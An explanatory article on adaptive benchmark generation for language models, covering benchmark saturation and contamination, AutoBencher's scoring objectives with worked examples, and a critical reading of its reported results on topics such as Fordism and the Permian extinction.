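# Adaptive benchmark generation that targets a particular model's weaknesses

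## Fixed tests, adaptive tests and the models that write them

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, it is usually a list of questions with known answers, and the result is a single number. Adaptive benchmark generation is a newer method in which one language model writes questions for another, receives the results, and writes more questions where the other model did badly. Researchers use it to find out where a particular model fails, which a general benchmark often leaves unclear. However, a search for failures nearly always finds some, and it takes further work to tell a lasting weakness of the model from a product of the search.

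An *item* is one test question together with its *answer key*, the answer that the test counts as correct, or with a scoring rule if the question has no single right answer. *Accuracy* is the share of items that a model answers correctly, and the *error rate* is the remaining share. A model that gets 45 of 50 items right has an accuracy of 90% and an error rate of 10%.

### What goes wrong with a fixed test

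Most benchmarks are *static*, meaning that their builders publish a set of items once and every model gets the same ones. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam over academic subjects, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, both work this way. Because the items are fixed, laboratories can compare their results without coordinating.

The best-known defect of a fixed test is that models reach the top of its scale. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks from 2018, saturated within a year, although its builders had thought it beyond the methods of the day. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives a newer example. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, a Claude Opus model scored 91.3% and a Qwen Plus model 90.4%, but their scores differed by more than 20 points on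 the harder SuperGPQA. On a test of 200 items, luck typically moves a score near 90% by about two points, so a gap of 0.9 points is almost no evidence of which model is better.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest observed. By this measure, nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks are saturated, and older ones are more likely to be. The exact share depends on how the formula handles test size. To stop very large tests from dominating the analysis, it treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100, which widens the margin of error and makes more leading models look tied. When they used the full item counts, only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same grade of saturation, though the ordering from most to least saturated barely changed.

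Benchmark items also leak into training data. Once a benchmark is public, people copy it into code repositories, forum threads and derived datasets, and the web crawls used to train the next generation of models pick up the copies, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence. The study gave four public base models (models not yet trained as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in its input. It did this for 96% of HumanEval, including the official solutions, and in one case reproduced a typing error from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did the same for 9%. When leaked items earned no credit, ERNIE's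 average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four to last. That rule is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised, but the probe misses memorised items that the model does not happen to recite.

For anyone who wants to repair a model, the worst defect of a benchmark may be its average score, which can hide the model's weaknesses. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates this with a 2024 breakdown of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, in which the overall score was 54% but topic scores ranged from 27% to 74%. Averages can also hide differences between models. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), pairs of models with nearly equal overall scores had a median gap of 1.24 percentage points overall and about 5 points by skill.

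Breaking the total score down by topic helps only if each topic has enough items, and Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown (2026) point out in *QuickScope* that a static set typically has few questions per concept. If a model gets seven out of ten items on a topic right, its true accuracy on that topic could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Adding items is expensive because, as Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, questions hard enough for leading models require subject experts and sometimes cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

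### The roles and the loop

For this reason, some benchmarks use a model to write the test items. The *target model* is the one whose weaknesses the test should expose. The *generator* is the model or program that writes the items. A *judge* is a model that scores free-form answers or checks items before use. These names vary from paper to paper. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) calls the generator the evaluator LM and the target the candidate LM, while *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms questioner and answerer.

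In each round, the generator proposes topics or kinds of question, then writes items with answer keys. The target answers the items without seeing the keys, and a judge or a simple comparison with the key scores the answers. The results go back to the generator, which proposes again.

In an invented example, someone wants to know where a model is weak on the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648). In the first round, the generator proposes three topics and writes 50 questions on each from encyclopedia articles that the target model is not given. One question asks which city hosted the peace talks between the Emperor and Sweden, and the correct answer is Osnabrück. The target gets 46 of 50 questions right on the main battles (92%), 44 on the leading commanders (88%) and 35 on the peace talks (70%).

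The generator now receives the three topics with their accuracies and an instruction to find harder ones. It starts from the topic with the lowest accuracy. For the second round it proposes the territorial clauses of the peace treaties, their religious clauses and, as a riskier guess, the coinage crisis in the German states in the early 1620s. The target gets 33 (66%), 31 (62%) and 21 (42%) questions right. A third round would presumably include more topics about money.

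Two rounds have led to the claim that this model does badly on the coinage crisis, which an ordinary history exam would probably not have shown. The claim may still be false, because the generator may have misread its articles and written wrong answer keys, or picked details so small that missing them means little. Judges are used partly to catch such problems. In the tournament that Chen and colleagues ran among ten models, an item reached the target only if all three judge models accepted it. The judges rejected between 8% and 30% of the items, depending on which model had written them, often because the generator's own working contradicted its key.

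### Fresh items and aimed items

People use "dynamic" and "adaptive" almost interchangeably, but the difference affects how to interpret a score. A *dynamic* benchmark can produce new items on demand, typically from *templates*, which are question patterns with slots. Lundy and colleagues describe a template that fixes a concept (such as addition), a setting (such as a hospital) and a point of view, then draws the numbers at random. Every model can get fresh items of the same kind, and there is no fixed list to leak, but the process does not react to the model being tested. The *SSP-Bench* (2026) framework compares how models rank on the old fixed set and on a new set from the same domain. If the rankings differ, the cause may be the models or how either test was built.

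In *adaptive generation*, the generator uses the target's earlier results to choose what to write next. In the invented case, a dynamic test would draw 50 new questions on the treaties for each model, while an adaptive test would move to coinage for one model and might move to naval supply for another.

| | Static | Dynamic | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the items | One published list | A template or program that draws new items | A generator that has the target's earlier results |
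| What two models get | The same items | Different items of the same kind | Different items, often on different topics |
| What a low score means | The model does badly on this list | The model does badly on this kind of item | At least that the search succeeded |

The categories can overlap. QuickScope, for instance, searches a dynamic benchmark adaptively, running more of its tests on the templates where the target seems to be failing.

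An older kind of adaptive test, used in computer-run exams for people, chooses each question from a pool according to the previous answer. Its scores are comparable because examiners measure the difficulty of every item beforehand. Wang and colleagues build on this approach. They model the chance that a test-taker passes an item as 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)), where θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the item's difficulty. The chance is one half when the two are equal and about 73% when ability is one unit higher. The researchers estimate the difficulties by running each item 40 times on each of nine reference models. If a new model is too strong or too weak for the pool, their program writes new items that the model passes about half the time. They estimate the difficulty of these items with the same nine models, so models tested on different items are still scored on one scale. *Are We Testing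 Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, states that in general the final score has to account for how the test chose its items.

A generator that searches for failures usually meets no such condition. Wang and colleagues observe that the tests these searches produce often fit only one target model and are hard to place on a shared scale.

### Why the score means something else

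On a fixed test, a score of 42% means that the model correctly answered 42% of a set of questions chosen without looking at its answers. An adaptive test includes questions because the model failed on them or on similar ones. In the extreme case, this *selection effect* makes the score uninformative. Brown and colleagues keep only the generated questions that the target model answered incorrectly, so its accuracy on the finished set is zero by construction. They use the set to describe in words the kinds of question that the model struggles with, and they concede that scores from adaptive evaluations are hard to interpret.

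A search for weak topics can also pick out a topic where the target scored low by chance. Suppose the target's real accuracy were 60% on all six topics of the invented case. With 50 items per topic, chance typically moves each score by about seven points, and the lowest of the six will on average be about 51%. The search would report that topic as the weak spot, but the target would score about 60% on a fresh batch of items. A score of 42% is lower than chance would usually produce, though a longer search makes such a score more likely. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study the opposite error, called the winner's curse, in which developers try many prompts on the same test items and report the best one, which then looks better than it will on new items.

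Bad items accumulate in the same way, and this is probably the more serious problem. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items, 5% of the answer keys are wrong, and the target's real accuracy is 90%. The target will miss 95 of the 950 sound items and disagree with the key on nearly all of the other 50, often because it is right. Keeping only the failures leaves about 145 items, and about a third of them have wrong keys, up from 5%.

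Targeting one model also biases comparisons with others. If the items came from a search against model A, A will tend to score lower on them than model B, whichever model is better. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) similarly warns that human-written adversarial questions depend on the model the writers were trying to beat, and that a large number of them can give rare cases too much weight.

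It may still be true that the target fails on a certain kind of item more often than on others, and new items can test this narrower claim. Chen and colleagues recorded the subject areas in which a target failed during the first two of every four games, then asked new questions in the last two. In areas where they had failed before, targets failed 31.4% of the new questions from the same generator, compared with 7.1% in other areas. When a different model wrote the questions, the figures were 18.3% and 3.6%.

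That is good evidence that the failures are not just accidents of single questions, but weaker evidence that they are specific to particular models. The figures pool ten models, two of which missed about a third of all their questions, and mathematics and logic generally produced more failures than the humanities. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between weak and strong models, or between hard and easy subjects. The same three judge models also decided which items were valid and which answers were correct, and human experts have not yet systematically audited their decisions.

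### From human adversaries to model-written tests

Tests that target a model's weaknesses existed before language models could write them. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding a single sentence to a passage could make question-answering systems fail. In 2019 Sakaguchi and colleagues used a model to discard questions that were too easy for Winogrande. In 2020 Nie and colleagues had people write questions against a live model over several rounds, with a stronger model in each, and Dynabench turned that procedure into a public platform the following year. Language models later began writing the tests. Perez and colleagues used one language model to provoke harmful replies from another in 2022, and Bai and colleagues had a model write exam questions from its own memory in 2023. AutoBencher combined reference documents with feedback from the target model in 2024, and by 2026 Chen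 and colleagues had leading models probing one another.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the failures are real. The developers of these methods report their own search runs and how much harder or more surprising the items became. Other researchers give a model the same question, or the same template with new values, many times to separate reliable failures from slips. Some change the model that decides which items to keep and check whether the items remain hard for other models. There are also audits of the items, experiments that change an item's wording or numbers without making it harder, and attempts to repeat the whole generation and compare the results. The developers' runs come first, and their results depend on what the generator is told to look for.

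## Definitions of a good question set: difficulty, separability, novelty and salience

A generator told only to write hard questions could fill a test with obscure trivia. To guard against this, Li and colleagues first define a good question set in terms that a program can calculate, then search for one. The set should be hard for existing models (difficulty), spread their scores apart (separability), rank them in an order that older tests do not predict (novelty), and cover a subject that matters (salience).

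### The formulas

The definitions apply to whole sets of questions. The generator turns a short description, c, such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution", into a dataset. A panel of models (Li and colleagues used 17) then answers the questions, and v is the list of each model's accuracy.

*Difficulty* is the lowest error rate that any model on the panel achieves:

difficulty = 1 − max(v)

A question set's difficulty is the error rate of the best model tested on it. The best model tested on MMLU scored 86%, so MMLU had a difficulty of 0.14. A higher difficulty leaves more room for future models to improve.

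*Separability* is the average distance between a model's accuracy and the panel's average, which statisticians call the mean absolute deviation:

separability = mean(|v − mean(v)|)

Li and colleagues include it because two models with nearly equal accuracies can swap places if someone drops a few of the items.

*Novelty* takes two steps. A linear regression looks for the weighted sum of the models' accuracies on earlier datasets, plus a constant, that comes closest to their accuracies on the new one. This gives a list of predicted accuracies, v̂. The formula then compares the order of the models in the two lists:

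novelty = 1 − rank correlation(v̂, v)

A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. Li and colleagues judge that MMLU lacks novelty because its ranking of models has a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from older tests such as ARC, a set of school science questions.

*Salience* is 1 if the description belongs to S, a set of important topics supplied by the user, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues suggest measuring importance by Wikipedia page views and set the threshold at 500,000.

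The aim is to find the description in S that maximises

J(c) = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability

where β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 10. The larger weight presumably makes up for the smaller scale of separability, which cannot exceed 0.5 and is usually far lower. Calculating J is expensive, since novelty and separability require answers from every model on the panel, so the search itself steers by the accuracy of a single model.

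### A worked example

Suppose four models have taken one earlier test and now take a new one.

| Model | Earlier accuracy | New accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 4 | 4 |

The best new score is 0.6, so difficulty is 0.4. The average new score is 0.4, and the four models' scores differ from it by 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so separability is 0.15.

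For novelty, the regression line that best fits the four pairs of scores is new accuracy = 0.6 × earlier accuracy − 0.05, which gives the predicted accuracies in the table. The predicted and actual ranks differ by 1, 1, 2 and 0 places, so the squared differences add up to 6. Spearman's rank correlation is then 1 − (6 × 6) / (4 × 15) = 0.4, and novelty is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

If the topic is salient, J = 0.6 + 0.4 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.5. Separability contributes 1.5 of the 2.5.

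### The panel decides what counts as difficult

Adding a stronger model to the panel lowers the measured difficulty of the same questions but can still raise the value of the objective. If a fifth model nearly solves the new test, scoring 0.9, difficulty drops from 0.4 to 0.1, but separability rises from 0.15 to 0.20, so the sum of the two weighted terms goes up from 1.9 to 2.1.

*HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test for models that search the web, gave a panel of five models 423 questions, 244 of which no model solved. Another 49 were solved by only one model, not necessarily the same one each time. Each of those 49 would also have looked unsolvable if the panel had left out the model that solved it. The models failed most often on the German and Indonesian questions. The paper notes that those questions may simply be harder, and error rates alone cannot distinguish that from a weakness in the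 languages.

Basing difficulty on the best model's accuracy also suits a search aimed at one target rather poorly. If the target gets 20% of a topic's questions right and another model gets 95%, the difficulty is only 0.05, although the target's developers would want to know about the topic. The search has to rely on novelty and separability to find such topics. These measures would probably find them if the target usually does well, as with Gemini Pro, which was strong on older history tests but weak on the Permian extinction.

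The main alternative to the panel's best score is its average. Li and colleagues use an average for safety tests, where they maximise the *attack success rate*, which is 1 minus the average share of harmful requests that the models refuse. If the four new accuracies in the table were refusal rates, the attack success rate would be 0.6, while the best-model formula would give 0.4. Difficulty based on the average is less sensitive to one strong new model, but adding a few weak models raises it.

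### Novelty can come from noise, or vanish

Novelty is high when the models' ranking is surprising, but a small test can produce a surprising ranking by chance. Chance typically moves a model's score on 50 items by about seven points (the standard error), and the difference between two models' scores by about 10 points if the scores vary independently. If one model's true accuracy is 50% and another's is 55%, a 50-item test will put the weaker model ahead about a quarter of the time.

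Suppose four models would each get 50% of the questions on a topic right in the long run. On 50 items, chance alone would produce a separability of about 0.05 and a novelty of roughly 0.5, and the best of the four would score about 57%. The objective J would be about 1.4, more than half of the 2.5 in the worked example, even though the models are equally good at the topic.

The worked example looks safer because Model C scored 23 points above its prediction, more than three standard errors on a 50-item test. The weight on separability also helps, since noise rarely reorders models that are far apart. But that weight applies to measured separability, which is partly noise, so the most direct remedy is to retest the chosen topic with more items.

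Novelty also depends on which earlier tests go into the regression. Suppose the four models had taken a second earlier test and scored 0.7, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. Subtracting 0.2 from each of these scores gives the new accuracies exactly, so novelty falls from 0.6 to 0 and J falls to 1.9, even though the questions and answers haven't changed. Leaving a relevant older test out of the comparison therefore raises the benchmark's measured novelty.

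Too many earlier tests cause the opposite problem. A regression with four adjustable quantities can fit any four numbers exactly, so three earlier tests and a constant would normally force the novelty of any new test on four models to zero. For a panel of 17 models, 16 earlier tests would have the same effect. Even with far fewer, each added test tends to lower novelty somewhat, even if it is unrelated to the new topic.

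Novelty can be 0 even in the case Li and colleagues use to explain it, where a normally weak model outperforms all the others. Suppose the new scores had been 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, exactly reversing the earlier order of the four models. A regression can use a negative weight, so it predicts that models with better scores on the old test do worse on the new one, and it gets the order right. Novelty is then 0, although most people would find the result startling. A perfect reversal is unlikely with several earlier tests and a large panel, but the formula measures how hard the ranking is to predict *after* seeing it, which is a weaker notion than surprise.

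### Page views and importance

A program can look up page views, and filtering by them excludes the most obvious trivia. But page views measure attention, and more people look up actors and recent scandals than interactions between two uncommon drugs, even though a hospital might care much more about the drug interactions. Since the user supplies S, a hospital can replace page views with its own list of topics, but then salience may mean different things in different benchmarks.

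The view count also measures interest in the whole article, so a salience rule based on it can still allow trivial questions about popular topics. An article on the Second World War, for example, easily exceeds 500,000 views, but a generator can use it to ask for the name of a minor supply officer. This problem probably matters most in an adaptive search, because strong models are likely to miss obscure details.

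### How the objectives pull against each other

Making salience a yes-or-no condition prevents the search from accepting an unimportant topic because it is difficult. In an example with invented scores, the events of 21 January 1923 are so obscure that the best model gets 10% right, so difficulty is 0.9. All the models score close to zero, so separability is only 0.03, and their order is nearly random, which gives a novelty of 0.7 and a J of 1.9. The Second World War has a difficulty of 0.1, a separability of 0.05 and a novelty of 0.2, so its J is 0.8. If salience were instead a term in the sum that added one point for important topics, the war would score 1.8, still below the obscure date. A larger bonus would reverse the order, but nobody knows what the right bonus is, and with any fixed value, some sufficiently hard piece of trivia would still score higher than an important topic.

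The salience condition treats every topic above the threshold as equally important, whether it has 510,000 views or 50 million. If models tend to do worse on less popular topics, the search will shift towards those that only just qualify.

Difficulty and separability conflict more directly. When the best model's accuracy is low, all the scores lie between zero and that low number, leaving little room to spread them out. Separability can be at most half of the best model's accuracy, which it reaches when half of the panel matches the best model and the other half scores zero. With the AutoBencher weights, each 0.1 of added difficulty lowers the maximum value of the separability term by 0.5. The two terms together are highest for a test that half of the models solve completely and the other half fail completely, even though the search is meant to find hard questions.

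Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, generated machine-learning questions from textbooks and compared them with the machine-learning parts of two existing tests. They measured difficulty and separability with the AutoBencher formulas, using a panel of 12 models. The last column of the table applies the AutoBencher weights to their figures.

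| Machine-learning questions | Items | Difficulty | Separability | Difficulty + 10 × separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21 | 0.762 | 0.056 | 1.32 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85 | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.87 |
| Islam and colleagues | 970 | 0.283 | 0.108 | 1.36 |

Humanity's Last Exam ranks first by a wide margin on difficulty alone, but the textbook questions move slightly ahead when separability has a weight of 10, so the ranking depends on the choice of weights. The separability of Humanity's Last Exam may also be mostly noise, because 0.056 is about one question on a 21-item set, and the best model got five right.

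None of the four definitions measures whether the answer keys are right. Suppose 10% of the keys in the worked example were wrong and every model missed those items. Difficulty would rise from 0.40 to 0.46, while separability would fall from 0.15 to 0.135 because every model's score would shrink by 10%. J would drop from 2.50 to 2.41, so the full objective protects slightly against bad keys. The search has no such protection because it is guided by accuracy, which wrong keys lower just as hard questions do. AutoBencher relies on *privileged information*, such as reference articles that the generator can read and the target cannot, to keep the keys correct.

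### Scoring single items

*SSP-Bench* criticises AutoBencher for giving one difficulty score to all the items under a description, and instead scores each item separately. An item's difficulty is the share of models in the panel that fail it, and its separability is p(1 − p), where p is the share that succeed. Separability is highest, at 0.25, when half of the models succeed, and zero when they all succeed or all fail.

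The two kinds of separability can disagree completely. If two models each answer half of a test correctly, but opposite halves, their accuracies are equal, so separability in the AutoBencher sense is zero. Yet every question has the maximum value under the item formula, which is the better guide here for finding one model's weaknesses.

SSP-Bench also defines novelty without using model scores. Each question is converted into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and novelty is the average distance from each new question to the nearest one in the old test. New wording on an old subject can therefore count as novel even if every model scores the same as before, whereas AutoBencher's formula would count it as a repeat.

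SSP-Bench tested its mix of objectives by selecting items from the same pool under different rules and giving each selection a quality score. The score combines how consistently repeated runs rank the models with how many pairs of models differ by more than one point. On safety prompts, random selection scored 0.896, difficulty alone 0.947 and the full mix 0.954. On factual questions, the figures were 0.835, 0.861 and 0.863. Difficulty apparently accounts for most of the improvement over random selection. But the quality score does not measure novelty or diversity, so the experiment could not have detected what those objectives add for other purposes.

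### Other meanings of difficulty

Several methods define difficulty without a panel. *BenchBench* (2026) instructs the generator to assign each question a level, from L1 for very easy recall to L5. This takes little effort, but the level is the generator's opinion and may not match what other models find hard. In *FAB-Bench* (2026), a system for generating questions about semiconductor manufacturing, experts rate difficulty from 1 to 5. When the developers let the program adjust its randomness and similarity threshold without changing the prompts, the average rating fell from 4.00 to 3.28. Each average comes from only 18 questions, and questions that experts consider hard may not be hard for a model.

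The most useful test is not always the hardest. *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025) uses a language model to adjust a benchmark's settings until its difficulty is close to a target. The results missed the target by 5.3% to 13.2% on average, two to four times better than the baselines.

A more basic objection is that error rate doesn't distinguish hard questions from long ones. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) argues that lengthening tasks such as word counting makes them "more tedious" and not more difficult. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks, even though the steps are equally hard. If this were the best model, AutoBencher's formula would give the 100-step tasks a difficulty of 0.63. Some researchers therefore weigh an item's failures against its complexity, so that a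 failure on a short, simple item counts for more. This works best when a program generates the items and records how many steps each one takes. It is much less clear how to count the steps in other questions, such as one about the Permian extinction.

### Diversity, coverage and realism

A search can also succeed by finding the same failure a hundred times, which diversity measures are meant to detect. SSP-Bench uses the smallest distance between any two questions in the set, and *ProEval* (2026) reports the spread of topics and embeddings alongside the failure rate. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups a model's similar failures into clusters and counts the clusters. Across its target models, the number of clusters correlated with the error rate at 0.86, which the paper presents as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways. The correlation may also arise because a model with 200 failures will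 usually produce more clusters than one with 20, even if the underlying causes are the same.

Coverage is the degree to which the questions reach every part of a subject. Islam and colleagues measure it by *normalized entropy*, which is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ divided by log N, where pᵢ is the share of questions on topic i and N is the number of topics. A set of 100 questions split evenly across four topics scores 1, while a set with 70 on one topic and 10 on each of the others scores about 0.68. The machine-learning questions in Humanity's Last Exam scored 0.68 and the generated questions scored 0.98. The generated set had an advantage because its writers produced questions chapter by chapter from the same textbooks that supplied the list of topics.

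The final stage of an adaptive search should concentrate on the topics where the target fails, so it should not aim for high coverage. Coverage matters more at the beginning, because a generator that proposes three history topics but omits economic history cannot find a weakness there. None of AutoBencher's four quantities would reveal the omission.

Realism, the degree to which questions resemble what people ask, is a separate criterion that matters most in tests of behaviour. The salience rule is the closest of the AutoBencher definitions to realism, but millions of people can read about a topic without asking a chatbot the questions that a generator writes about it.

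## Search by topic: how AutoBencher works and what its experiments found

The objective J scores a question set but does not produce one. To find a good set, AutoBencher searches by topic.

### The search, round by round

The generator starts with a broad domain, such as history. Each round of the search that Li and colleagues describe then has five steps:

1. The generator reads the list of topics tried so far, with the target's accuracy on each, and proposes five new topic descriptions. The prompt asks for topics on which accuracy will be low.
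2. A filter removes descriptions that are not salient. For factual questions this is the page-view rule, and for mathematics the researchers decide by hand.
3. The generator writes about 50 questions with answer keys for each remaining description.
4. The target answers the questions, and a judge compares its answers with the keys.
5. The program adds each description and its accuracy to the list.

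After the last round, the program calculates J for every description on the list and picks the one with the highest value. The generator then writes a larger set of 300 to 500 questions on that topic.

In an example from Li and colleagues, the list after one round shows accuracy of 90% on important events in the Second World War, 93% on key figures in the Industrial Revolution and 70% on the history of science. The generator has to infer from these topic names and scores alone why the history of science was harder and which other topics might be hard for the same reason. In the actual history runs, it proposed topics including the Renaissance, alchemy, heresy in Christianity and a Wikipedia list of inventors killed by their own inventions.

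The January 2024 version of GPT-4 served as both generator and judge, and each search ran for eight rounds. Li and colleagues used three target models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7B and Mistral-7B, chosen to cover different levels of ability. One search cost about $15, and roughly three quarters of the text it processed went into writing questions. Testing the whole panel of 17 models added about $30 to choose the winning topic and $15 for the final test, which brought the cost of a finished benchmark to about $60, still cheap compared with expert-written tests.

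### Why novelty comes last

Novelty and separability need answers from the whole panel, and the program measures them only in the final re-ranking, when about 20 descriptions remain. The re-ranking needs all those answers anyway, so the delay probably saves more time between rounds than money.

As a result, the generator gets no feedback on which topics change the usual order of the models. It can target hard topics, but it finds surprising ones only by chance, and the re-ranking can only choose among topics the search has tried.

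AutoBencher's best-known findings concern Gemini Pro, a Google model that the search never targeted. Gemini Pro did badly on questions about Fordism, which came up in the search against Mistral-7B, and the Permian extinction, which came up in the search against GPT-3.5 Turbo. It took these tests only as a member of the panel.

### Privileged information

A generator that writes questions from memory will get some answer keys wrong, because language models sometimes make things up. It also cannot reliably write questions harder than those it can answer, so it is poorly suited to testing a stronger model. AutoBencher addresses both problems by giving the generator privileged information.

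For history, economics and science, the program retrieves the Wikipedia articles most relevant to the topic, and the generator writes each question and answer from them. The target model answers without the articles, so each question must make sense on its own. Li and colleagues also check that the answer's wording overlaps with the article's.

For mathematics, the generator writes a question together with Python code that solves it. AutoBencher runs the code and uses the output as the answer key. The target model is not allowed to run code, and Li and colleagues did not prompt any of the models to reason step by step.

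For other languages, the generator writes the question and answer in English from Wikipedia, and a second model translates both. This gives a weaker advantage over the target because the translator is also a language model. Li and colleagues concede that the translator is unreliable for languages with little available text.

AutoBencher's economics questions were much easier when it generated them without the articles. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo answered all of them correctly, so the set's difficulty was 0, and the median model scored 95%. With the articles, difficulty was 0.32. A comparison with LM-Examiner, Bai and colleagues' memory-based system, also suggests that the articles make questions harder. ChatGPT scored above 97% on the LM-Examiner questions and about 60% on AutoBencher's. This is weaker evidence than the economics experiment because the two systems also differ in topics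 and search method.

Privileged information does more to make AutoBencher's answers correct than to keep its questions on topic. One of the mathematics topics it selected was the probability of two dependent events. A sample question asks for the chance of rolling a 1 on a die and then flipping tails on a coin, and the code correctly gives 0.0833. But the roll and the flip are independent, so the question doesn't test its topic.

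### Gains over human-made tests

Li and colleagues compared the generated sets with 15 MMLU subjects in history, economics and science, seven sets of basic mathematics problems, and XOR QA, a question-answering test in seven languages. They report that the generated sets lower the rank correlation with other tests by 27%, raise difficulty by 22%, and widen the accuracy gaps between models by 1%. They also say the improvements "hold across all domains", but their results contradict this.

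| Domain | Novelty: human-made | Novelty: AutoBencher | Separability: human-made | Separability: AutoBencher | Difficulty: human-made | Difficulty: AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.103 | 0.440 |
| Economics | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.321 |
| Science | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.400 | 0.475 |
| Multilingual | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
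| Mathematics | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.178 | 0.122 | 0.386 | 0.514 |

Separability falls in mathematics, and difficulty falls steeply in the multilingual domain. If the multilingual figures are right, the best model answered 89% of AutoBencher's questions correctly, so the search did not find a hard set. The two numbers may instead have been printed in the wrong rows.

The headline percentages are percentage-point differences, and they match the average over only history, economics and science. Over all five domains, the gain in novelty rises to 0.35, but the gain in difficulty shrinks from about 0.22 to 0.06, and separability falls slightly. If the multilingual numbers are in the wrong rows, the five-domain gain in difficulty would be 0.26 instead of 0.06.

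The 0.40 difficulty for the human-made science benchmark is also doubtful. According to an appendix, Claude 3 Opus averages 81% on MMLU science, which would put the difficulty at 0.19 at most. With that baseline, AutoBencher's gain in science would be much larger than the table shows.

The comparison probably overstates AutoBencher's advantages in difficulty and novelty. MMLU is multiple choice with four options, while AutoBencher's questions require a written answer. A model that knows half of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 62% on multiple choice and 50% on written answers, so some of the added difficulty comes from the format. As for novelty, an MMLU history exam is closely related to other MMLU subjects, so the earlier tests predict its ranking of models well, whereas a generated set has no such related tests.

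### What the feedback contributes

To measure the effect of adaptation, Li and colleagues ran a version that gave the generator no past results. They asked it for salient, difficult and diverse topics, and kept the final re-ranking.

| Domain | Difficulty: human-made | Difficulty: no feedback | Difficulty: full search | Novelty: no feedback | Novelty: full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.103 | 0.257 | 0.440 | 0.24 ± 0.07 | 0.39 ± 0.10 |
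| Economics | 0.056 | 0.206 | 0.321 | 0.34 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |
| Science | 0.400 | 0.144 | 0.475 | 0.35 ± 0.12 | 0.39 ± 0.06 |

Feedback roughly doubles the average difficulty, from 0.20 to 0.41. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a generator can use a target's results to find harder topics. The increase is to be expected, since accuracy is the only result the generator receives.

Feedback's effect on novelty is much less certain, because the ranges with and without it overlap in all three domains. About two thirds of the gain in novelty over human-made tests remains without feedback, so most of that gain seems to come from the narrow topics, the new question format and the re-ranking.

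In science, the version without feedback has a difficulty of 0.144, below both the 0.400 of the human-made sets and the lower baseline of 0.19 in the appendix. This contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that this version still beats the human-made sets on every measure.

### Gemini Pro, Fordism and the Permian extinction

Li and colleagues present two topics as gaps in Gemini Pro's knowledge that ordinary tests had missed: Fordism, the system of mass production and high wages associated with Henry Ford, and the Permian extinction, the most severe extinction known. Gemini Pro usually ranked sixth of the 17 models on economics, but it came 15th on Fordism, below the much smaller Mistral-7B. On the Permian extinction it fell from seventh to 14th and answered only 26% of the questions correctly.

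The Fordism result probably comes from very few questions. Li and colleagues' accuracies for the 17 models are all multiples of 1/42, rounded to two decimals, which suggests a set of 42 questions. If so, Gemini Pro got 20 right, and three more correct answers would have moved it from 15th place to a tie for ninth. The accuracies for secret societies, the winning history topic, also fit a small set, of 43 questions. If these are the small sets from the search, the topics may have won partly through lucky scores, another case of the winner's curse.

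A retest with new questions would settle much of this, and Li and colleagues ran one for a related reason. They worried that AutoBencher might have found a quirk in how a model responds to GPT-4's questions rather than a gap in its knowledge. So they asked crowdworkers with access to Wikipedia to write about 50 challenging questions on each winning topic. The table tracks the six surprising results they name.

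| Topic | Model | Usual rank | Rank on GPT-4's questions | Rank on human-written questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fordism | Gemini Pro | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Fordism | OpenChat-3.5 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Permian extinction | Gemini Pro | 7 | 14 | 5 |
| Permian extinction | Claude 2.0 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Secret societies | Gemini Pro | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| Secret societies | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | 3 | 7 |

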